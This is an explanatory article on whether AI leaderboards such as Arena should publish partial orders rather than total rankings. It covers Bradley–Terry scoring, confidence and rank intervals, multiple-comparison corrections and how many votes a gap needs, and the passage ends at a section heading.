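# Should AI model leaderboards report partial orders instead of total rankings?

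## How arena leaderboards turn votes into a ranking

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by how well they perform. Many leaderboards score models on a fixed set of questions with known answers. An arena leaderboard uses people's preferences instead. A visitor to a website types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site's operator then computes a ranking from a very large number of votes. The best-known arena site is Arena, whose main list puts 427 language models in one numbered column.

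A single ranked list is a total order, meaning that of any two models, one ranks above the other. A partial order ranks one model above another only where the evidence supports it, and may leave other pairs unranked. Which one a leaderboard should publish depends on how much the votes can establish, which depends on how the leaderboard turns them into a ranking.

### Arena from 2023 to 2026

Arena began in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project of LMSYS, a group at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), reported 4,700 valid votes after about a week. Its December update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), reported more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models. The project was later renamed LMArena, became a company in 2025, and is now called Arena. Preqin's *Arena*, an investment database profile, lists Anastasios Angelopoulos (the chief executive),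 Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica as founders.

On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard was based on 9,241,799 votes. Arena also runs separate boards for web development, search, document analysis and image understanding, and for making and editing images and video. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in November 2025 Arena added narrower text lists for eight occupational categories, including medicine and law, and an "Expert" list built from the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. Some newer boards depend less on votes. The Agent Arena, live since June 2026, scores models on behavioural signals such as whether users download the files an agent makes, and an Alignment Index, added in October, measures failures such as unauthorized actions.

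Voting on Arena is free, and the company earns its money from private evaluations. Its *FAQ* names the customers as enterprises, developers and "model labs", so some of the companies ranked on the leaderboard also pay its publisher. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put revenue from this service at an annual rate of 100 million dollars in June. Arena raised 150 million dollars at a valuation of 1.7 billion in January 2026, after a seed round of 100 million the previous May, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), on the investment site HedgeCo.Net, reports that Arena raised another 200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of 3.1 billion, and that Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round.

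### From a prompt to a vote

In Arena's standard procedure, called a battle, a user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer or calls a tie. The models' names appear only after the vote, according to Arena's *How It Works*. The site then draws two new models, even if the user stays in the same chat. Anonymity matters because a user who knew which answer came from a famous company might vote for the company. Arena therefore excludes from its rankings any vote cast after the user has seen the names, and all votes from the mode in which users pick the two models themselves.

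Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from battles that begin as ordinary one-model chats. It was already converting 10% of those chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Users in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena estimates both biases and corrects for them when it fits the ranking model.

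Arena doesn't count every vote. It filters out some of the prompts that users submit repeatedly, and tightening this filter in July 2025 removed about 10% of votes. It also discards conversations in which the user tries to get a model to reveal its name (under 4% of votes) and, since September 2025, votes from users whose voting looks statistically abnormal.

The operator decides which models to pair. At the launch in 2023, LMSYS first paired models that it expected to be well matched, then switched to drawing all pairs with equal probability to cover the whole field. Under the Arena policy of April 2026, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only. The other battles can include unreleased models, which developers test privately under code names. How often Arena picks each model has been controversial. *The Leaderboard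 Illusion*, a 2025 paper, found that Arena put models from a few companies, especially Google and OpenAI, in many more battles than the rest.

### From votes to scores

A raw win rate would be a poor basis for a ranking, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Chess has the same problem, and LMSYS began with the chess solution, the Elo system. Elo updates ratings after every game:

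new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

After each vote, an Elo system changes a model's rating by a constant, K, times the difference between its actual and expected results. The actual result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is calculated from both models' current ratings. An unexpected win therefore changes the ratings more than an expected one.

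The final ratings depend on the order of the votes. If models A and B both start at 1,000, with K at 32, and each wins one vote, the model that wins last finishes ahead. Suppose A wins first, rising to 1,016 while B falls to 984. A is now the slight favourite, so B gains a little more than 16 points by winning the second vote, and the ratings end at 998.5 for A and 1,001.5 for B. If B wins first, the final ratings are reversed. Giving recent results more weight is reasonable for chess players, because they improve and decline. A fixed version of a language model does not, so the order of its votes should not affect its rating.

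In December 2023 LMSYS moved to the Bradley–Terry model, a method for analysing paired comparisons from 1952, and reported much more stable ratings. Bradley–Terry gives each competitor one score. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

or, put differently, the logarithm of the odds that A wins equals a − b. Nobody observes the scores. A computer looks for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable, by maximising this sum over all votes:

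sum of w × [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

Here p is the formula's probability that the first model wins that battle, y is the user's vote (1 if the first model won, 0 if it lost, ½ for a tie), and w is a weight. Because the terms are added together, the order of the votes doesn't affect the result. In the example above, A and B get equal scores either way. At the maximum, each model's weighted count of wins equals the count the formula predicts against the opponents it met.

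Because all the scores come out of one calculation, two models can be compared even if voters have never compared them directly. Suppose A beats C in 60% of votes and B beats C in 55%. The log-odds are 0.41 and 0.20, a difference of about 0.20, so the formula predicts that A would beat B about 55% of the time. Arena needs this inference because its 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs. That would be roughly 100 votes per pair if the votes were spread evenly, but they are spread unevenly. A model retired in 2023 has never been paired with one that arrived in 2026, so the two can be compared only through chains of shared opponents.

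The weights w date from July 2025, when Arena began to weight each battle in inverse proportion to how often its matchup appears. A vote from a rare matchup now counts for more than a vote from a common one, so that new or retired models with few votes are fairly represented. Arena acknowledges that this makes the scores noisier and their confidence intervals wider. If Bradley–Terry described the votes perfectly, the weights would affect only this noise. To the extent that it doesn't, they also shift the scores themselves, because a model's score then depends on how heavily each opponent is weighted.

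LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the open-source code behind the leaderboards, also describes an extension of the formula that adds a term to a − b for each feature of a battle that might sway voters. Arena uses such terms for the two biases in converted chats and for "style control", which separates a model's score from the effect of things like length and formatting. A style-controlled score thus estimates how a model would do if both answers had the same style. The operator has to decide where to apply such corrections. In August 2025, Arena went back to plain Bradley–Terry on its search board after noticing that style affects votes on search answers differently.

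### What a gap in points means

Arena reports the scores on the chess scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. To get there, one multiplies the Bradley–Terry scores by 400/ln 10, about 174, and adds a constant. The constant is arbitrary. A score of 1,500 means nothing by itself, and only differences carry information:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

| Gap in points | Expected share for the higher model | Margin (its share minus the other's) |
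|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 52.9% | 5.8 points |
| 50 | 57.1% | 14.3 points |
| 100 | 64.0% | 28.0 points |
| 400 | 90.9% | 81.8 points |

For small gaps, seven points on the scale come to about one percentage point of win rate.

These shares count a tie as half a win for each side, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* does for a public set of Arena votes. Ties are so common that the three leading models lose between 23% and 26% of their votes when Arena fits the text list without them. If a quarter of all votes are ties, a 20-point lead means that about 40 users in 100 prefer the higher model, 35 prefer the lower one and 25 see no difference. Half-wins pull every pair towards 50%, so dropping ties widens the gap between first and fourth place from 19 points to 24.

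Scores at the top of the list are close together. On 22 November 2026, Arena had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520, which gives Carbon an expected 51% of the vote between the two. Against the fifteenth model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which had 1,493 points, Carbon's expected share is 55%. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model nearly 300 places below the leader with 1,305 points, should take about 22% of the vote against Carbon.

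Arena also publishes a confidence interval for each score, a range that allows for the luck of which votes happened to come in. A slightly earlier copy of the list, from before Google's Gemini 4 Neon joined it, had these six models at the top:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 |
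| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,375 |

In the last step, Arena sorts the models by score and gives each one a unique rank. It also shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, which is the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. On 22 November, Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder held ranks 3 and 4 even though both showed 1,512 points.

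### What the numbered list takes for granted

Reading the list as a statement about which model is better requires three assumptions, and the arithmetic goes through whether or not they hold.

One assumption is that there are enough votes. The fit produces a score whether it has a thousand votes or a hundred thousand, and the sort treats both scores alike. In the table above, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points, but its score was uncertain by 10 points in either direction. More votes can fix this, at least for models that stay on the site long enough.

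The second assumption, that the users form one population, can be wrong however many votes are collected. The sum above includes every vote, regardless of who cast it or for what task, so it produces a pooled ranking. If half the voters prefer A to B by 60 to 40 and the other half prefer B by the same margin, the pooled vote is even and A and B get the same score, although neither group is indifferent. A million more votes would only make that score more precise. The mix of voters and tasks can also change while the models stay the same. When Arena began including votes from converted chats, it noted that these leaned towards coding and towards longer and harder prompts, and it warned that scores might shift slightly.

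The third assumption is that a single number can describe each model. Under Bradley–Terry, log-odds add up, so if A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, then A must beat C in 69%. In real votes, C might beat A instead, for example because C is strong in exactly the respect in which A is weak. No set of three scores can reproduce such a cycle, but the software still returns scores. If each model wins its favourable matchup by 60 to 40, with equal numbers of votes in each matchup, the fit gives all three the same score and wrongly predicts an even contest in every pair. A handful of extra votes would then be enough to separate the scores, and the leaderboard would rank the models first, second and third.

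## What a partial order says, and why two models may be left unranked

A ranking is a collection of statements of the form "A is above B". Every kind of ranking discussed here is transitive, meaning that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. No model can be above itself. The kinds differ in what they allow when neither of two models is above the other.

A total order, such as Arena's rank column, doesn't allow this case at all.

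A ranking with ties, which mathematicians call a weak order, lets models share a place. If A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. The models therefore fall into tiers, with every model in one tier above every model in the next.

A partial order drops that last requirement. It can place A above C while leaving B unranked against both. An unranked pair is different from a tie. A tie means that two models are equally good, whereas one model in an unranked pair may be much better than the other, and the leaderboard doesn't show which.

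With three models there are 6 possible total orders, 13 rankings if ties are allowed, and 19 partial orders. Six of the partial orders cannot be expressed as rankings, even with ties. In each of these, one model is above another and the third is unranked against both, a pattern that is common on leaderboards.

### How to draw one

A partial order is usually drawn as a Hasse diagram, with better models higher on the page. A line joins two models if one ranks above the other and no third model ranks between them.

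```
      A
     / \
    B   C
     \ /
      D
```

One model is above another if a route that only goes down leads from the first to the second. Such a route leads from A to D, so A is above D, and a separate line between them would be redundant. No downward route connects B and C, so they are unranked. B and C are level here, but moving C up a little wouldn't place it above B, because height alone doesn't determine rank. A total order drawn this way is a single vertical chain.

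The diagram also represents every total order that doesn't contradict it. Order theorists call these its linear extensions. Four models can be listed in 24 ways, and only two of these fit the diagram: A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) use linear extensions to express uncertainty in *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models*. Their method produces a Hasse diagram of language models whose linear extensions include the true ranking with a chosen probability, such as 95%. More rankings remain possible when the data support fewer pairwise orderings.

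In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a whole leaderboard as a partial order, using benchmark scores instead of votes. They ran ten models repeatedly on four benchmarks and drew an arrow from one model to another only when the runs provided enough evidence to establish that the first has the higher average score. They call the remaining pairs unresolved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two runs settled 41 of the 45 pairs. An ordinary leaderboard would have ranked the other four pairs too, often wrongly. In 9 of 20 runs, the ranking from that run alone differed from the ranking based on all 20, and all the reversals were among three closely matched models. The operator can also require a minimum gap, so that an arrow means, for example, "better by more than one percentage point". Two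 such arrows in a row then guarantee a gap of more than two points.

The same can be done with the six models at the top of Arena's list. Take a simple rule: one model ranks above another if its whole confidence interval lies above the other's. (This is stricter than necessary, because two scores can differ reliably even if their intervals overlap a little.)

| Model | Score interval | Models above it | Models below it |
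|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,516–1,536 | none | the three Claude models |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,517–1,527 | none | the three Claude models |
| Muse Wonder | 1,505–1,517 | none | none |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,501–1,513 | both Gemini models | none |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,500–1,508 | both Gemini models | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,500–1,506 | both Gemini models | none |

In the Hasse diagram, the two Gemini models are at the top and the three Claude models are underneath, with a line from each Gemini model to each Claude model, six in total. Muse Wonder has no lines because its interval overlaps or touches all the others, so it is unranked against every other model, although Arena lists it third. The rule ranks 6 of the 15 pairs. Of the 720 ways to list six models, 72 are consistent with those six results, including Arena's numbered list.

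### Why unresolved pairs don't sort into tiers

Sorting such a result into tiers of models that the votes don't separate can misrepresent it. For example, the votes rank Gemini 4 Carbon above Claude Opus 5.5 but don't separate Muse Wonder from either. Putting all three in one tier hides the difference that the votes have established. If Muse Wonder shares a tier only with Carbon, the list places it above Opus 5.5 without evidence. If it shares one only with Opus 5.5, the list places it below Carbon without evidence. Giving each model its own tier, with Muse Wonder in the middle, makes both unsupported claims.

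"Not distinguishable from" is not a transitive relation, because small differences add up. Economists met the problem in the theory of preferences, where they had generally assumed that indifference is transitive. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped the assumption. People can't perceive arbitrarily small differences in how much they value things, so his theory includes a "just noticeable difference", the smallest change in value that a person can detect. In the simplest version, this threshold is a fixed number t, and

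A is above B if score(A) > score(B) + t

An order of this kind is a semiorder. Suppose t is 10 points and three models score 1,500, 1,507 and 1,514. The two 7-point gaps are too small to rank one model above another, but the 14-point gap between the lowest and highest scores is large enough.

A fixed threshold doesn't quite suit a leaderboard, because some scores are much more certain than others. Carbon's is known to within 10 points and that of Claude Opus 4.6 to within 3. In 1970 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn studied the more general case in which each item has an interval of its own width:

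A is above B if the lower end of A's interval > the upper end of B's interval

This gives an interval order. A semiorder is an interval order in which all the intervals are equally wide. Unequal widths matter in practice when a new model arrives. Suppose three established models score 1,500, 1,510 and 1,520 points, each with an uncertainty of 3 points, and a new one scores 1,510 with an uncertainty of 15. The established models are in a definite order, but the newcomer is unranked against all three. This can't happen in a semiorder, because when the widths are equal and three models are in a definite order, any fourth model must be above or below at least one of them. The newcomer could be the best of the four or the worst, so it doesn't belong in any single tier.

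Between the top of Arena's board and Granite 4.1 8B, 222 points below, scores fall by less than a point per place on average. Even the narrowest interval in the table above is six points wide, so neighbours on the list will rarely be distinguishable, although the order of the first and last is clear. Any tier boundary has to fall between two neighbours, so it will usually put two models in different tiers when the votes don't show which is better.

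### What Arena's rank spread leaves out

Arena calculates the two ends of the rank spread for a model M from the confidence intervals:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower end is above M's upper end

worst rank = 1 + number of models whose upper end is above M's lower end

The best rank counts the models that are certainly ahead of M, and the worst rank counts all those that might be. The second line should count only models other than M. Taken literally, it also counts M itself, because M's upper end is above its own lower end, and the weakest of three models could then come fourth. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) defines rank intervals this way. With n models, M's interval runs from one more than the number reliably above M to n minus the number reliably below it.

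Arena adds that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. This rule can discard a result that the intervals establish, as three models are enough to show:

| Model | Score interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10–12 | 1–2 |
| C | 8–11 | 1–3 |
| B | 7–9 | 2–3 |

A's interval lies entirely above B's, so A is above B. But because C's interval overlaps both, the rank spreads of A and B both include rank 2, so A counts as tied with B under Arena's rule.

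A and B can each come second, but not in the same ranking. A is second in the order C, A, B, and B is second in the order A, B, C. A is ahead of B in every ranking that the intervals allow. The overlap rule does not account for this because it treats the models' possible ranks as independent.

A careful reader could still recover the result from the three spreads. A's worst rank is 2, so one model must be below it. That model can't be C, whose best rank is 1, so it must be B. But few people will do this on a list of 427 models, especially when the publisher has told them that overlap means a tie.

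The same thing happens with the real scores. If the six models from Arena's list were the only ones on the board, Carbon's spread would be 1–3 and each Claude model's would be 3–6. These spreads all include rank 3, so under the rule Carbon would be tied with the three Claude models, even though their intervals are entirely below its own. The spreads overlap because Muse Wonder, with a spread of 1–6, could finish first or last.

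### Four reasons for leaving a pair unranked

So far, pairs have gone unranked because their scores were uncertain. That is one of four reasons, and more votes don't remove them all.

The simplest reason two models may be left unranked is that they have too few votes, which can be fixed by collecting more. Argon has about five times as many votes as Carbon and half the uncertainty. With enough votes, the intervals of any two models will separate unless the models are exactly equal.

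Two models may also be left unranked because groups of users disagree about them, even when the scores are very precise. Suppose that programmers rank four models A, B, C, D and novelists rank them B, A, D, C. Both groups place A and B above C and D, but they disagree about the order of A and B and the order of C and D. A leaderboard that reports only what the groups agree on would rank four of the six pairs and leave these two unranked. The result is always a partial order, because if both groups place one model above a second and the second above a third, then both place the first above the third.

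More votes from each group can show that an apparent disagreement was due to chance, which is a real possibility when one group is small. If the groups truly differ, more votes will only confirm the difference. The operator can then publish a ranking for each group or leave the pair unranked for users in general.

Two models can be left unranked because their order varies by prompt, just as it can vary by user. Wang and colleagues place one model above another only if it is better on every prompt in the domain being studied, such as a branch of medicine. A missing line between two models in their diagram can therefore mean either that there is too little data to rank them or that each is better on some prompts.

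Two models may also be left unranked because no chain of comparisons links them. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that comes close, from a public set of Arena votes on 52 models. On Italian creative-writing prompts, voters preferred an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI's o3 to an experimental Amazon Nova model. Nobody compared a model from the first pair with a model from the second. Bradley–Terry still ranked all four, from best to worst: Llama, o3, Nova, GPT-4.1 mini.

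The formula can compare two models that never met if a chain of comparisons connects them. If Llama and o3 had both met some fifth model on Italian prompts, the formula could compare them through it, as it does for most pairs on Arena. If no such chain exists, one can add 100 points to both o3 and Nova, or subtract 1,000, without changing the gap between them or the predicted vote share for any two models that met. The new scores then fit the votes exactly as well as the old ones, so the votes contain no information about how the pairs stand relative to each other. For this reason, Avelar Menendez and colleagues' method requires that chains of comparisons connect all the models.

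Software can still print an order in this situation. Many programs add a small penalty that pulls scores towards zero. With two unconnected pairs, the penalty centres each pair's scores on zero, so the two models with the larger gap between them take first and last place. The Italian ranking has this pattern, though chains of comparisons through other models could also have produced it.

Score intervals can't represent two unconnected pairs either. Suppose Llama's interval is wholly above GPT-4.1 mini's and o3's is wholly above Nova's. If Llama's lower end is at least as high as o3's, then Llama's interval is also wholly above Nova's. If o3's lower end is higher, then o3's interval is also wholly above GPT-4.1 mini's. Either way, the intervals imply a ranking for a pair that nobody compared. A partial order can leave the two pairs unconnected, and its Hasse diagram is then two separate lines.

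Rank intervals would not show which model beat which. Both winners would have an interval of first to third, and both losers an interval of second to fourth. These intervals would be the same if Llama had beaten Nova and o3 had beaten GPT-4.1 mini.

More votes help here only if they connect the pairs. Ten thousand more votes between Llama and GPT-4.1 mini would not help. A single vote for Llama over o3 would connect the pairs, but without a penalty, the formula would fit that vote best by making the gap between them infinite. A finite estimate requires results in both directions, and a precise one requires many more. Models that have left the site will never receive these votes.

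The last reason is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This can occur even if voters have compared every pair many thousands of times. A partial order can't include any two of these results without contradicting the third. For example, "A above B" and "B above C" together imply "A above C", but C beat A in the votes. A partial order could keep one result, such as "A above B", and leave the other two pairs unranked, but the choice of which result to keep would be arbitrary. The neutral choice is to leave all three pairs unranked. The partial order can still rank the three models against others, so if each of them beats D, then D goes below all three.

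Cycles also occur in real data. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) presents a graph of human preferences from Arena data in which so many models are connected in loops that no single list can agree with every preference. Some loops come from chance results in close matchups, and more votes would remove those. More votes would make a true cycle more certain, but the partial order would still leave its models unranked relative to one another, as it would for three models that nobody had compared. A leaderboard has to publish the head-to-head results to show readers the cycle.

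## When the votes settle which of two models is better

The simple rule ranked one of Arena's top six models above another only if their score intervals didn't overlap. Each interval describes the uncertainty in a single score, but the order of two models depends on the gap between their scores, and that gap is usually less uncertain than the two intervals suggest.

### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

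Suppose two scores each have a 95% interval of ±5 points and their errors are independent. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), so each score has a standard error of 2.55 points. The gap would be wrong by the full 10 points only if one score were 5 points too high while the other was 5 points too low, which rarely happens. The standard error of the gap is therefore less than the sum of the two:

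√(2.55² + 2.55²) = 3.6 points

Multiplying the standard error of the gap by 1.96 gives 7.1, so a gap of 7.1 points is enough to rank the two models at the 95% level. But their confidence intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 10 points. Requiring non-overlapping intervals would falsely rank two equally good models about 0.6% of the time, compared with 5% for a 95% test.

The errors are often linked as well, which separate intervals can't show. If a model C had a lucky run of votes against both A and B, both of their scores come out too low, and the gap between them hardly moves. The full formula includes this link as a covariance:

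variance of the gap = variance of a + variance of b − 2 × covariance of a and b

Separate intervals also depend on an arbitrary choice of reference model. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Chatbot Arena fixed one Mixtral model's score at 1,114. That score therefore has no uncertainty, and every other model's interval measures its gap to the Mixtral model. A different reference model would change all these intervals, but not the gap between A and B or its standard error.

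Among the top six models on Arena's list, 9 of the 15 pairs pass a 95% test of the score gap if the models' errors are independent, compared with 6 under the non-overlap rule. Gemini 4 Carbon (1,526 ± 10), for example, leads Muse Wonder (1,511 ± 6) by 15 points, more than the required √(10² + 6²), or 11.7. The test also ranks Gemini 4 Argon above Muse Wonder, and Muse Wonder above Claude Opus 4.6. The non-overlap rule could not rank Muse Wonder against any of the other five.

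### Fifty models make 1,225 pairs

A 5% error rate is tolerable for one comparison, but a leaderboard of 50 models has 1,225 pairs to compare. If all 50 models were equally good, a separate 95% test of each pair would produce about 61 false rankings on average. Even the non-overlap rule would produce about seven.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 1,225 pairs, each test may then be wrong only 0.004% of the time, and the chance of even one false ranking on the whole board stays below 5%. The price is a larger required gap:

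| What the operator tests | Standard errors required | Gap required if each score is ±5 |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, chosen in advance | 1.96 | 7 points |
| Whether two intervals overlap | 2.77 | 10 points |
| One model against 49 others | 3.28 | 12 points |
| All 1,225 pairs | 4.10 | 15 points |

The non-overlap rule is thus too strict for a single pair and too lenient for a whole leaderboard.

For Arena's top six models, correcting for 15 pairs removes the three rankings that the gap test had added and leaves the six rankings from the simple rule. But these models come from a list of 427. Correcting for all 90,951 pairs on that list leaves only two of the 15 pairs ranked, with Argon above both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

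The number of pairs to correct for depends on how people will use the result. A company that decided in advance to compare its current model with one possible replacement needs only one test. Readers of a public leaderboard choose their comparisons after seeing the list, and they tend to notice the most striking gaps, which are also the most likely to be partly due to luck. An operator who publishes an order for all pairs should therefore correct for all of them.

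Some corrections are less conservative than Bonferroni. Holm's procedure sorts the results from strongest to weakest and tests the strongest at the Bonferroni threshold for all K tests, the next at the threshold for K − 1, and so on until one fails. It never settles fewer pairs than Bonferroni. Avelar Menendez and colleagues instead simulate the chance errors in all the gaps together, using their estimated variances and covariances. In each simulation they record the largest error, measured in standard errors. They then replace 1.96 with the value that 95% of these largest errors fall below. The gaps share scores, so their errors aren't independent, and this method accounts for that.

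### From settled pairs to a partial order

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the scores, and calculate the gap and its standard error for every pair.
2. Find the multiplier t that makes the intervals for all the gaps hold at once with 95% probability.
3. Rank A above B if a − b > t × (standard error of a − b). The interval for the gap then excludes zero. Leave all other pairs unresolved.
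4. For each model, count the models ranked above and below it to get its rank interval.

The result is always a partial order if every pair uses the same t. Suppose A ranks above B and B above C. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it exceeds t times the sum of their standard errors. The standard error of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard errors, so A also ranks above C, and no cycle can appear.

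With 95% probability, every ranking in this partial order is correct and every rank interval contains its model's true rank. This is stronger than a separate guarantee for each model, which would allow 5% of the intervals to be wrong. Someone who only wants to know one model's rank can test just the comparisons between that model and the others, which gives a narrower interval.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues use a method that the economists and statisticians Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm developed in 2024 to rank neighbourhoods by social mobility and countries by school achievement. According to Avelar Menendez and colleagues, the 2024 work also showed that rank intervals based on separate score intervals can be needlessly wide, and that the bootstrap, a popular shortcut, can fail.

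The bootstrap draws votes at random from the existing ones, with repetition, to make a new set of the same size. The analyst ranks the models on the new set, repeats this many times and reports the range that contains, say, 95% of each model's ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, tested the method on simulated leaderboards of 10 or 30 models whose true scores they knew. They aimed for coverage between 90% and 98%. When some models were exactly equal, the bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks only 66% of the time on average, while intervals from pairwise tests with Holm's correction covered them 98% of the time. Without ties, both methods reached at least 98%.

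Bootstrapped rank intervals can be too narrow when models are tied, because each resampled set of votes inherits the luck in the original votes. Suppose ten models are equal, so any of them could rightly hold any rank from 1 to 10. The model with the worst luck will come last in the original votes and near the bottom in most of the resampled sets, so its interval might run from 7 to 10. The bootstrap treats the observed gaps as real and adds more noise to them, whereas a test of each gap checks whether noise alone could have produced it. The same problem arises when the differences between models are much smaller than the noise, because the observed order is then almost no evidence of the true one.

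### How many votes a gap needs

The number of votes required depends mainly on the size of the gap. Suppose two models meet directly and the better one wins a share p of the votes. The number of votes needed to detect its lead is approximately

votes = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% test. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real lead of this size four times out of five. The 0.25 is the variance of a nearly even vote. Correcting for 50 models means replacing 1.96 with 4.10, which roughly triples the number of votes needed.

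| Gap in points | Expected share | Direct votes, one pair | Direct votes, correcting for 1,225 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 | 118,000 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 | 7,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 | 1,200 |

Halving the gap between two models quadruples the votes needed to settle which is better. The table assumes no ties. If a quarter of votes are ties and each counts as half a win, the votes needed fall by about a quarter, because a tie adds less noise than a win or a loss.

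Few pairs on Arena will ever meet 38,000 times, so most of the evidence about a pair comes from battles with other models. Each of those votes is weaker evidence than a vote from a direct battle. If A and B each play well-measured opponents of similar strength, each model needs twice as many votes as the table shows, so the pair needs four times as many in total. Resolving a 5-point gap this way takes about 76,000 votes for each model. Of the top six, only Claude Opus 4.6 had that many.

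The same reasoning predicts the width of a score interval from the number of votes:

half-width of the 95% interval ≈ 680 / √votes

For Carbon, with 4,273 votes, this gives 10.4 points, and Arena published 10. For Argon, with 20,779 votes, it gives 4.7, and Arena published 5. For Opus 4.6, it gives 2.3, less than the published 3, perhaps because Arena's weights make the scores noisier. A developer or reader can therefore estimate, before the votes arrive, roughly how precise a new model's score will be. After 1,000 votes, the score will be uncertain by more than 20 points either way, which is more than the gap between first and fourth place on 22 November.

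With enough votes, an operator can show that one model leads another even when the lead is too small to interest anyone. A 5-point lead may not matter to someone choosing a model. An operator can exclude such leads by requiring a minimum gap, as Gao and colleagues' leaderboard does, but this takes more votes. Showing that a model with a true lead of 20 points is ahead by more than 5 takes nearly twice as many votes as showing that it is ahead at all.

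### What the Arena votes have settled

Neuhof and Benjamini applied Holm's correction to a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes from 2025. They fitted one score for each of the 45 models with more than 2,000 battles. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model whose rank interval contained a single rank, which was first. OpenAI's o3, listed second, could have been anywhere from second to seventh. The average interval covered about eight ranks.

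These votes still divided the list into blocks of 1, 7, 32 and 5 models, since no interval extended across the boundaries after 1st, 8th and 40th place. They also settled many pairs within the block of 32. The model in 9th place, for example, had an interval of 9 to 11, and the one in 25th place had an interval of 24 to 32. Reporting the four blocks as tiers would have hidden that difference.

The corrected intervals matched Arena's own rank spread for 23 models, were wider for 21 and narrower for one. This close match is partly a coincidence. The rank spread separates two models only when their intervals don't overlap, which requires a gap of 2.77 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction for comparing one model against 44 others requires about 3.25, and Holm's correction is slightly more lenient. Testing separate intervals and ignoring the number of comparisons are both mistakes, but they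 nearly cancel at 45 models. On a list of several hundred, only the second mistake grows.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues used the same public set to ask a more detailed question about ten models. In their version of Bradley–Terry, each model has a basic score plus an adjustment for each of ten prompt labels, such as "Code" or "Math". They left out ties and calculated a 95% rank interval for each model separately. For prompts labelled only as code, they found:

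| Model | Estimated rank | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 1 | 1–4 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 | 1–4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 1–8 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 3–8 |
| o3 | 6 | 4–9 |
| Mistral Small | 7 | 4–9 |
| Gemma 3 | 8 | 4–9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9 | 6–10 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 | 9–10 |

Code had the narrowest intervals. Across all ten categories, the average interval covered nearly seven of the ten ranks. Only 2 of 100 intervals contained a single rank, placing Grok 4 first on prompts labelled "Specificity" and Nova Pro last on those labelled "Creativity". Estimating eleven numbers per model from the votes, instead of one, made each number less certain. An operator who replaces a single leaderboard with many specialised ones can expect the same loss of precision.

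A smaller analysis in the same paper covers five older models and an earlier public set of about 55,000 votes. Here the scores vary with the length of the prompt, and the intervals hold for all five models at once. For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the votes settled nine of the ten pairs, all but GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1. Beyond 1,127 tokens, they settled none, and every model's interval ran from first to fifth. The method assumes that each score changes in a straight line with length, so a small uncertainty in the slope becomes a large uncertainty in the score for long prompts. Votes can support a leaderboard's ranking well for the prompts that most users submit and provide almost no evidence about unusual ones.

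### Which observations count as independent

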